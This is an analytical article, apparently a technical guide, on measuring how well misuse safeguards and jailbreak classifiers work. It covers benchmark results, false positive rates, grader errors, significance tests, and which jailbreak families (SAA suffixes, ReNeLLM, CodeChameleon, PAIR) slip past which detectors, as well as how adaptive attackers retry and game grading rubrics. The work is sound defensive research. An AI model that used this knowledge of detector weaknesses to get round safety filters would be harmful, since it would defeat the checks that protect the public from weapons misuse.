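BELLS has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones cover 11 categories with 30 prompts each. BELLS also has more than 5,000 adversarial prompts, made from direct prompts using role-play templates, encodings such as Base64, and PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another.

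The BELLS score combines the detection rate on jailbreaks, the detection rate on direct harmful prompts and the FPR on direct benign prompts:

BELLS score = ¼ × jailbreak detection + ¼ × direct detection + ½ × (1 − FPR)

These are the results for eight of the eleven systems. The paper's table swaps the headings of the two detection columns, as CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* shows, so the headings are corrected here.

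| System | Jailbreaks flagged | Direct harmful prompts flagged | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
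| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than all five products. GPT-4 flagged more harmful prompts of both kinds than NeMo, Lakera Guard and LangKit, with fewer false alarms, so it beat them however one weighs missed prompts against false alarms. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which Mariaccia and colleagues admit may have given it a slight advantage, but this can't explain the other five models' results.

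The comparison with LLM Guard and Prompt Guard is less clear because both focus on jailbreaks and similar attacks, and aren't meant to catch direct harmful questions. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter faces every kind of misuse. That is a good reason not to use either product alone, but it doesn't show that they are bad at detecting the attacks they were built to detect.

The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. A safeguard that never flags anything scores 0.5, which is why LLM Guard gets 0.700 even though it misses nearly every direct request. The formula gives one percentage point of FPR the same weight as one point of average detection. With Google's weights, which count one point of FPR as much as ten points of detection, LLM Guard would rise from ninth place to third, and GPT-4 would stay first.

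The FPR in the score also excludes harmless questions inside jailbreak templates. The accompanying blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some products flagged these questions, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard had an FPR of zero in BELLS, but in Waibl and colleagues' later test it flagged 56.6% of the benign prompts in their own jailbreak set. Its BELLS result is therefore weak evidence of how it treats unusual but harmless prompts.

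*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* ranked Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best tools overall and found that a general model, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, had too many false positives. This seems to contradict BELLS, but the two studies are consistent if a general model has to be fairly capable before a simple instruction makes it a good safeguard. In BELLS, NeMo also ran on GPT-3.5 and had the highest FPR of all eleven systems.

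### Newer comparisons

The BELLS result no longer holds for ordinary harmful prompts. In Waibl and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of 300 benign prompts. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3% and took nearly four times as long per prompt.

Much of the change probably comes from which products the researchers tested. Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately chose products missing from an earlier benchmark, so their comparison left out strong classifiers such as IBM's Granite Guardian. Their conclusion covers only five products, but the paper's title states it more broadly.

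Yu and colleagues' results for complete responses show the same pattern. Averaged over five test sets, F1 was 0.861 for GPT-5.5 with a simple instruction and 0.787 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 0.885 for Qwen3Guard and 0.887 for their own SentGuard. These scores are at default settings, so different thresholds could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the specialised classifiers.

General models still did better on jailbreaks. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the median FPR was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for dedicated detectors, which often flagged harmless requests phrased like attacks. On prompt injection, where the attacker tries to override the model's instructions, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and the best general model caught 69.2%. But the researchers had prompted the general models to look for harm, and an injected instruction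 needn't be harmful.

The wording of the instruction also affects the results. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on ordinary prompts from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues gave every model the short version. This treats the models equally, but a company would choose the wording that works best for its model.

### Streaming metrics

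For streamed responses, a comparison also has to measure how early a classifier flags an unsafe response. Yu and colleagues use Detection@k, the share of unsafe responses that a classifier flags within the first k sentences. On WildGuardTest, Detection@2 is 89% for SentGuard and 39% for GPT-5.5.

Detection@k counts from the start of the response, while detection delay counts from the point where the harm begins:

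delay = sentence of the first flag − first unsafe sentence

If the harm begins in sentence five and the flag comes in sentence six, the delay is one sentence. Detection@2 would count a flag in sentence two as a success, even though the response contained nothing harmful yet. Delay is therefore a better measure for responses that turn harmful late, but someone has to label where the harm begins.

A classifier's average delay can mislead if it counts only the responses the classifier flags. Suppose 100 responses are unsafe from the first sentence. One classifier flags 60 of them in that sentence and misses the other 40, so its average delay is zero. Another flags the same 60 in the first sentence and the other 40 in the fourth, so its average delay is 1.2 sentences, even though it is clearly the better classifier.

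The streaming FPR is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags at any point. A classifier can get a high Detection@k by flagging almost everything. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 75% of unsafe responses within two sentences, second only to SentGuard, but it also flagged 59% of the safe ones.

GPT-5.5, like the generative form of Qwen3Guard, performs poorly on partial text. On the Safe-RLHF test set, it had an F1 of 0.907 on complete responses, but when it checked responses sentence by sentence, it flagged 29% of the safe ones at some point. A fair comparison would set each classifier's threshold so that all have the same streaming FPR, then compare their Detection@k or delay.

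### Errors in the labels

All of these measurements assume that the labels are right. A few wrong labels distort the results most at a low FPR, because harmful texts mislabeled as benign push the threshold up, as can happen with WildChat. If 50 of 10,000 "benign" test texts are actually harmful, even a perfect classifier can flag only ten of them at an FPR of 0.1%. At that threshold it catches about 20% of the harmful texts, although its AUC is 0.9975.

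Labels for responses often come from a grader, a language model that classifies the answer to a jailbreak prompt as harmful or not. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders sort the same 900 responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader.

Some tests count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. This can include harmless answers, such as an explanation of how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Bin Safi's reference grader labelled 468 of the 900 responses as something other than a refusal, but only 152 as compliance. Suppose the reference grader is right and an output classifier flags 95% of the 152 harmful responses and 5% of the other 316. If a tester labels all 468 as harmful, the classifier's measured TPR is 34% instead of 95%.

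Other graders make the opposite mistake and label too few responses as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only nine responses as compliance and missed 144 of the reference grader's 152, mostly by calling them evasive. If a tester counts every response outside those nine as benign, a classifier that flags 95% of the 144 missed responses and 1% of the truly harmless ones has a measured FPR of 16%.

High agreement between graders can hide the fact that one of them never uses a label. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of another model's responses as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) therefore reports FPR and miss rate as well as agreement when comparing six graders with the majority vote of three experts. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader used each label,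 which takes no extra effort and would have shown that Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label.

The reference grader isn't reliable enough to treat as ground truth. In one sample, human annotators put the compliance rate at about 27%, while the reference grader put it at 16.5%.

### Is the difference real?

An AUC should come with a confidence interval, which is approximately:

AUC ± 1.96 × SE

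Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC, A, uses two quantities, Q₁ and Q₂, which are commonly approximated as A / (2 − A) and 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUC of 0.95 measured on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. With 1,000 of each, it runs from 0.94 to 0.96.

Two overlapping intervals don't prove that there is no difference. If both classifiers score the same texts, an unusually hard set lowers both AUCs, so the difference varies less than either AUC alone. With a correlation of r between the two estimates:

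SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose two safeguards have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 on 100 texts of each kind, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.019. If the correlation r between the two AUC estimates is 0, the difference of 0.02 is 0.8 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. If r is 0.9, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

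The DeLong test estimates this standard error directly from the scores. For each harmful text, calculate the share of benign texts that score lower under each classifier, and subtract one share from the other to get D. For each benign text, do the same with the share of harmful texts that score higher, and call the result E. Then, with h harmful and b benign texts:

SE of the difference = √(variance of D / h + variance of E / b)

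Dividing the difference in AUC by this standard error gives the test statistic, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

For verdict-only systems, the McNemar test uses only the texts on which the two systems disagree. If one system catches m harmful prompts that the other misses, and the other catches n that the first misses:

test statistic = (m − n)² / (m + n)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one system catches 22 more prompts than another. If m is 30 and n is 8, the statistic is 12.7. If m is 120 and n is 98, it is 2.2, so the same lead could be due to chance. This explains why two systems in Waibl and colleagues' test could both catch 92.9% of harmful prompts when only one was significantly worse than the leader.

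These formulas assume that the test texts are independent. The 8,233 harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' largest jailbreak set are all variations on ten requests. GPT-5.4 caught 91.8% of the prompts. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the researchers' interval allows for the repetition and runs from 83.7% to 99.8%.

Bootstrapping can account for repeated variations of the same request, and it also works for the TPR at a fixed FPR. A tester draws a new sample of the same size from the original requests, with replacement, and includes all the variations of each request drawn. The tester does the same for the benign texts, resets both safeguards' thresholds to give the chosen FPR, and calculates the difference between their TPRs. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. With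 only ten original requests, even this interval is rough, and adding more variations of them would hardly improve it.

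## Known jailbreak prompts: the curve before and after

Waibl and colleagues' largest jailbreak set contains ten requests, each in more than 800 versions on average. A safeguard may flag some versions and miss others, so a ROC curve measured on plainly worded requests doesn't show how well the same safeguard will detect jailbreaks. Testers can measure the difference by rewriting the harmful requests as jailbreaks and changing nothing else.

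### Changing only the wording

The tester first scores a set of plainly worded harmful requests and a set of benign texts, sets a threshold for the chosen FPR and records the TPR. The tester then replaces each harmful request with a jailbreak version of it and scores the new prompts. This is a static attack because the jailbreaks come from a fixed collection and don't change in response to the safeguard.

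The benign texts and the threshold stay the same, so the FPR can't change, and any change in TPR comes from the jailbreak wording. If the jailbreaks score lower than the plain requests, the point for each threshold moves straight down on the ROC graph.

If jailbreaks lower every harmful score by one standard deviation, the AUC of the classifier from the normal model drops from 0.95 to 0.83.

| FPR | TPR on plain requests | TPR on jailbreaks |
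|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 4% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 85% | 52% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |

At an FPR of 1%, the classifier loses about two-thirds of its detections. To get back to catching half of the harmful prompts, the company would have to lower the threshold until the classifier flagged about 9% of benign texts.

A shift of one standard deviation is realistic. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier stopped 76.64% of unsafe prompts without jailbreaks and 39.19% with them. In the normal model, a one-standard-deviation shift produces almost exactly that drop. But the 39.19% is an average over ten kinds of attack, and the shift can vary a lot between them.

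### Six filters and ten attack families

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests six filters on 417 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a harmful prompt from an existing test set and a benign prompt on the same topic, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a question about how bomb technology has evolved. The paper then tests the same filters on jailbreak versions of the harmful prompts from ten attack families.

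The table gives the share of prompts that four of the filters flagged. The jailbreaks were aimed at the open model Vicuna-7B. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes that training on it would make to a model's weights) with those of known unsafe prompts. o3 is OpenAI's reasoning model, used here as a classifier. Xin and colleagues call the SAA family "Adaptive", although its prompts don't adapt to the filters here.

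| Prompts | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, on the same topics | 5% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 77% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| SAA | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| TAP | 64% | 84% | 86% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 50% | 76% | 78% | 99% |
| DrAttack | 49% | 59% | 17% | 97% |
| ReNeLLM | 41% | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| CodeChameleon | 2% | 35% | 0% | 97% |

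Llama Guard and GradSafe catch nearly the same share of plain requests, but Llama Guard catches 86% of ReNeLLM prompts and GradSafe only 1%. A company that tested only plain requests would have missed this difference. The o3 filter loses hardly any detections on jailbreak prompts, but it costs about one cent per conversation and has the highest FPR of the four. Its FPR would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, since few users ask about topics like the history of bombs.

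SAA raised the detection rate of OpenAI's filter from 77% to 100%. A jailbreak can get past a model's training and still make the prompt easier for a separate filter to spot.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly all of these attacks. This claim is weaker than it sounds because one of their filters, Prompt Guard, flagged nearly every jailbreak but also every benign prompt. The o3 results are better evidence for the claim, if a company can accept the false alarms.

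The study also supports checking responses as well as prompts. In CodeChameleon attacks on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the responses, and 13% of the exchanges got past both checks. Some exchanges that get past the filter are harmless. On Vicuna-7B, 45% of CodeChameleon exchanges passed both checks, but the attack produced harmful answers to only 12% of the requests even without a filter.

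### Benign requests written as jailbreaks

If the benign texts are kept fixed, a classifier could score well by learning to flag anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if it also flagged a recipe request written as a role-play. A tester can check for this by putting benign requests into the same jailbreak templates.

Waibl and colleagues tested safeguards on both harmful and benign prompts in two of their jailbreak sets. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard caught under 7% of the harmful prompts. Lakera Guard caught 92% and LLM Guard 52%, but these two also flagged between 41% and 64% of the benign prompts. Much of their apparent success therefore came from flagging the jailbreak template.

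The choice of benign texts can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, with the model's own refusals. The threshold was first set so that a probe flagged as many ordinary harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 1%. At that threshold, the probe caught 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the model had answered. This advantage over refusals disappeared when the threshold was matched to the model's refusal rate on reworded harmless prompts, probably because the rewording had raised the scores of harmless prompts too.

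### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues looked at both the benign and the harmful side of the problem. They tested five detectors on four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), using jailbreaks from twelve families. Four of the detectors use the guarded model's internal computation:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious.
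- GradSafe compares gradients, as in Xin and colleagues' test.
- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusals.
- A linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses for reference.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable each stretch of a prompt's text is. It is a simple baseline that needs no access to the model's activations.

MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the k nearest benign ones. If the nearest five are benign, malicious, benign, malicious and benign, and k is 3, the benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 5, which average 3. If the nearest three were all benign, the average would be 2. MTK does this at every layer, and a second program then flags prompts whose sequence of averages is unusual for a benign prompt.

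The researchers first set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

For MTK and the probe, the Dolly threshold was too low for real users partly because their benign reference data included other Dolly prompts, which gave new Dolly prompts unusually low scores. The small calibration set doesn't explain this, because a threshold set on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did.

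Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. Both FPR columns below come from held-out ToxicChat prompts, and the detection rates are averages over the twelve attack families.

| Detector and model | FPR, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
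| MTK, Llama 3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |

In each row, only the detector's threshold has changed. Measuring FPR on Dolly and detection on jailbreaks would show MTK catching 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 at an FPR of about 5%. For real users, the FPR at that detection rate is nearly 24%.

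### The same requests with and without a suffix

All the published SAA prompts ask for essentially the same thing, so a detector's result on them might depend on that one request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different harmful requests and scored each one with and without an SAA suffix. These are MTK's results, with the threshold set for an FPR of 5% on ToxicChat.

| Guarded model | AUC without suffix | AUC with suffix | TPR without suffix | TPR with suffix |
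|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 93.5% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 0.978 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 0.781 | 0.745 | 6.7% | 1.8% |

On Llama 3, MTK catches nearly every request without the suffix and almost none with it. The suffix makes no real difference on Mistral, and on Vicuna MTK misses most requests even without it.

The Llama 2 result shows that AUC can be a poor measure of a jailbreak's effect. With the suffix, the AUC is still 0.940. For that AUC, the normal model predicts a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 5%, but the measured TPR is 11.2%.

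The scores of these prompts are probably bunched tightly together. If every SAA prompt got the same score and 6% of benign prompts scored higher, the AUC would be 0.94, but the TPR would be zero at an FPR of 5% and 100% just above 6%. The published SAA prompts on Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, with the TPR rising from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

A company guarding Llama 2 could therefore fix the problem by accepting a few more false alarms. On Llama 3, the same fix would cause many more. If the jailbreak scores are bunched as tightly there, an AUC of 0.851 means that about 15% of benign prompts outscore the jailbreaks, so the company would have to flag about 15% of benign prompts to catch them.

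Sometimes no threshold would help. On the published SAA prompts for Llama 3, the linear probe has an AUC of 0.586, barely better than guessing. A company that sees a low TPR for an attack family should also check the AUC for that family to help decide whether to move the threshold or change the detector.

### Detection at an FPR of 1%

An FPR of 5% is already too high for a service that blocks what it flags. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the target FPR to 1%, no internal detector on Llama 3 caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the twelve families.

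| Detector | Mean AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK has the highest AUC and the highest TPR at a 5% FPR, but at a 1% FPR the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. These FPRs are approximate, because about ten of the roughly 1,000 calibration prompts determine each threshold at 1%. On the 500 test prompts, MTK flagged 0.6% and the probe 0.4%, so the probe's advantage didn't come from a looser threshold.

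Windowed perplexity does badly overall, but at an FPR of 1% it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. This detector measures how improbable text is, and SAA suffixes look improbable. It did much worse on jailbreaks that read like normal writing.

The two kinds of detector could be combined. On Llama 2, the linear probe catches 36.3% of attacks on average across the twelve families at this threshold, but no SAA prompts. If the service also blocked whatever windowed perplexity flags, it would catch every SAA prompt, which would raise the average to at least 44.6%. The combined FPR would be at most 1.8%.

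Other research has found jailbreak prompts that are easier to detect than plainly worded malicious ones. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the activations of small language models. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% at almost every layer for six attack families, while the activations for plainly worded malicious prompts partly overlapped with those for benign prompts in the early layers. Jailbreaks of this sort share a pattern that a classifier can learn even if it can't tell what the request is about.

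The gaps between families also appear in models that read images. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors at an FPR of 1%. GradSafe did well on one attack set, MML, and poorly on two others, HADES and UMK, while HiddenDetect did the opposite. The paper's own method did best on HADES and UMK but had trouble with MML.

Tehabsim and colleagues' detection rates are not a reliable guide to current commercial safeguards. Their four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained their probe on 1,600 prompts and never gave it responses. Anthropic trained its probe on full exchanges, using a much larger model, and that probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in the company's own test. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, so their comparison between detectors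 is rough.

Their TPR includes attack prompts that would have failed. When the researchers read 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Many of the missed prompts may have done little damage. But their attackers submitted published prompts without trying to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker should do better.

### Changing the reference prompts

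If a detector misses an attack family, an obvious response is to add examples of that family to its data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that didn't overlap with the test prompts. They then reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%.

| Guarded model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other 11 families, before | Other 11 families, after |
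|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary malicious ones left SAA detection near zero on Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the SAA gains on those two models came from the SAA-style examples. But MTK caught fewer attacks from the other families on every model, and on Mistral it became nearly useless. On Llama 3, the average over all twelve families rose only from 72% to 75%, which obscures the large gain on SAA and the losses elsewhere.

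With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts the researchers randomly drew. The overall AUC varied relatively little across repeated runs. The settings in MTK's published code gave the best average AUC of all the runs for three models and the second best for the fourth, so repeating the test with other random choices will probably give somewhat worse results.

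This instability is partly due to how MTK works. It flags prompts that are unusual compared with benign ones, but these aren't always closer to the malicious references. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of their nearest benign neighbours than benign prompts did. The malicious references for Llama 2 also included three badly formatted texts, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. The more of these texts a random draw included, the higher the AUC for SAA tended to be, so some of MTK's apparent performance came from formatting errors.

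### Jailbreaks left out of training

A detector can do well on an attack family simply because its training data included that family. To estimate how well it will detect new jailbreaks, testers have to keep some families out of training and test on those.

Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers this way. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues built the attempts from ten requests about chemical weapons. They combined published jailbreaks, attacks from Anthropic's internal testing, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They then discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so that a broken jailbreak couldn't count as a success for the safeguard.

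The 95% figure comes from 5,681 attempts using only techniques that had not been applied to make altered copies of the training examples. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and some were designed to get around classifiers. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

Assuming the model still refused everything it had refused without the classifiers, the classifiers stopped at least 94% of the jailbreak attempts that would otherwise have worked. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations, they added only about 19 refusals.

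Several differences could explain why this result is far better than any in Tehabsim and colleagues' test. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, check the response as well as the prompt, and are much larger than a linear probe. They also learned from many altered versions of each example. In separate experiments, detection generally improved as Sharma and colleagues used larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of alteration. Larger prompt classifiers also showed a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks.

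Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks from its own collection while keeping the FPR below set limits. If that collection included the held-out attempts, the 95% figure is too high, but only slightly, because Anthropic adjusted only two thresholds. The 5,681 attempts are also based on only ten underlying requests, so they are weaker evidence about other requests than their number suggests.

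The comparison shows what classifiers add to a model, but not how rewording a request changes the classifiers' TPR, because it doesn't include their TPR on the same ten requests in plain language. Readers also can't tell from the overall figure of 95% whether the successful attempts came from many techniques or a few. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by reporting that no single transformation got answers to all ten requests.

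### Why an average over families can mislead

When a tester pools several attack families and uses the same benign texts and threshold for all of them, the overall TPR is a weighted average:

pooled TPR = q₁ × TPR₁ + q₂ × TPR₂ + … + qₘ × TPRₘ

Here q₁ to qₘ are the families' shares of the jailbreak prompts in the test. The pooled AUC is the average of the families' AUCs, with the same weights. Suppose that ten families are of equal size, and nine have a TPR of 95% while the tenth has a TPR of zero. The pooled TPR is 85.5%, but if attackers learn which family works and all switch to it, the safeguard catches none of their prompts.

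Whoever assembles the test determines how much each family of prompts counts, and these weights may not match the mix that attackers would use. In Tehabsim and colleagues' collection, the largest families have 500 prompts and the smallest has 19. Counting every prompt equally would make the smallest family almost irrelevant, while averaging over families gives it the same weight as the others. A good score on either average doesn't protect a company from a single family that gets through.

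A detector's AUC can vary widely between attack families. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, lists AUCs by family for several detectors. On Vicuna-7B, one of these detectors has an AUC of 0.976 for SAA and 0.608 for Zulu, whose attacks use the Zulu language.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs above 0.98 for all its classifiers. The paper studies diffusion language models, which start from a response made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps. One linear classifier reads the model's activations for the prompt, and another reads its activations for the blank response. The paper's system, ReFuse, takes a weighted average of the two scores and decides before the model writes anything.

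On the language model Dream-7B, the prompt classifier and ReFuse both have an AUC of 0.9998. Under the normal model of scores, a classifier with that AUC would catch about 97% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 0.1%. Yet 88.89% of ReNeLLM attacks succeeded against the prompt classifier, and 87.22% against ReFuse. An attack succeeds only if the classifier misses it and the model gives a harmful answer, so both classifiers must have missed most of these prompts.

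The AUC and the attack results almost certainly come from different prompts. The appendix with the ROC curves doesn't list the texts used, but they probably came from the classifiers' own test split. That split contains about 200 prompts from the same sources as the training data, and its harmful prompts are plainly worded. An AUC of 0.9998 is believable on such prompts, but it measures the classifiers' performance before jailbreaks are applied.

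Averaging over attacks also hides the problem. ReFuse's average attack success rate on Dream-7B is 13.23% over nine sets of prompts, one of which is plain requests. The rate is 4% or lower on seven of the sets, and ReNeLLM alone contributes 9.7 of the 13.23 percentage points.

Combining the two classifiers helped against some families. On another model, LLaDA-8B, 63.43% of attacks from the DIJA family got past the prompt classifier and produced harmful answers. The response classifier reduced this to 6.29%, but it let through 30% of attacks from the PAIR family, compared with 1.67% for the prompt classifier. ReFuse let through 8.57% of DIJA attacks and 0.56% of PAIR attacks. Hazimeh and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the results for each family, because a reader who saw only an AUC near 1 would have no reason to suspect that ReNeLLM still works.

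## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Tehabsim, Xin and their colleagues collected their jailbreaks in advance, so blocking one prompt had no effect on the next. A real attacker sees that the service blocked a prompt, changes the prompt and tries again.

### Keeping the prompts that pass

A ROC curve describes how a classifier scores two fixed sets of texts. Suppose a classifier flags 99 of 100 harmful prompts at an FPR of 0.1%. An attacker who sends all 100 finds out which one passes, then sends only that prompt and close copies of it. The TPR against this attacker falls to near zero, even though the classifier, the threshold and the FPR have not changed.

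If every try has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 tries passes is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a TPR of 99.9%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries for the same chance of success. To hold that chance at 1% over 100 tries, the company needs a TPR of about 99.99%. In the normal model, a classifier with a TPR of 99% at an FPR of 0.1% must flag about 4.5% of benign texts to reach a TPR of 99.99%.

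Real tries are not independent. A classifier might catch 99 attack methods every time and always miss the hundredth, which also gives a TPR of 99% on an even mix. An attacker who picks one method at random and tries 100 versions of it then has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries each method once is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from what the service blocks, so their later tries may be better. The 63% is therefore only an illustration of how quickly a small miss rate adds up.

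### What a useful jailbreak has to do

Getting one prompt past a classifier may not help an attacker much, because the disguise can make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with four answer choices each. It got 74.2% right when they asked plainly, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

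A novice trying to make a weapon can't tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as universal only if it gets highly detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain.

A jailbreak that works only some of the time is worth much less when an attacker needs help with every step of a process. One estimate, based on the best participant in a 2025 test, puts the chance of a detailed answer at each step at 60% and the chance of a partial one at 40%. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

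This calculation probably makes the safeguard look too good. It treats the steps as independent, but a method that works on one step is likely to work on the next, and an attacker can retry a failed step with another method. The steps also differ in difficulty. In the 2025 test, only four of the participants' reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

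### Grading against a rubric

Anthropic uses a rubric to decide whether a jailbroken answer is detailed enough to count. The rubric lists specific points that a useful answer should contain. To create it, a model without safeguards answers the question several times, and a language model lists the points those answers have in common. A language model grader then checks how many of these points the jailbroken answer covers.

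In most of Anthropic's tests with human attackers, an answer passes if it gets at least half the score of an unguarded model. If unguarded answers cover ten points on average, an answer must cover at least five to pass. The grader can score answers in other languages, and one example in Sharma and colleagues' paper is in French.

Participants in the 2025 test exploited the rubric. Some asked for very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume. Others reworded a question until it looked harmless and got general technical information that overlapped with the rubric. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's, so the rubric probably exaggerated some successes. The rubric can also miss harm, because an answer that earns only half the points may include the one item a novice couldn't have found elsewhere.

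### The 2025 tests

For its first large test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of the system, and offered up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, they could retry once after learning which answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This is the source of the "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcements. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

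None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine contained passing answers to more than six, so the finding of "no universal jailbreak" depends on requiring all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any company's product. A threshold that strict leaves an attacker far fewer harmless-looking prompts that can get through. The test therefore shows that a classifier can resist skilled people for thousands of hours, but not that it can do so at an FPR of 0.1%.

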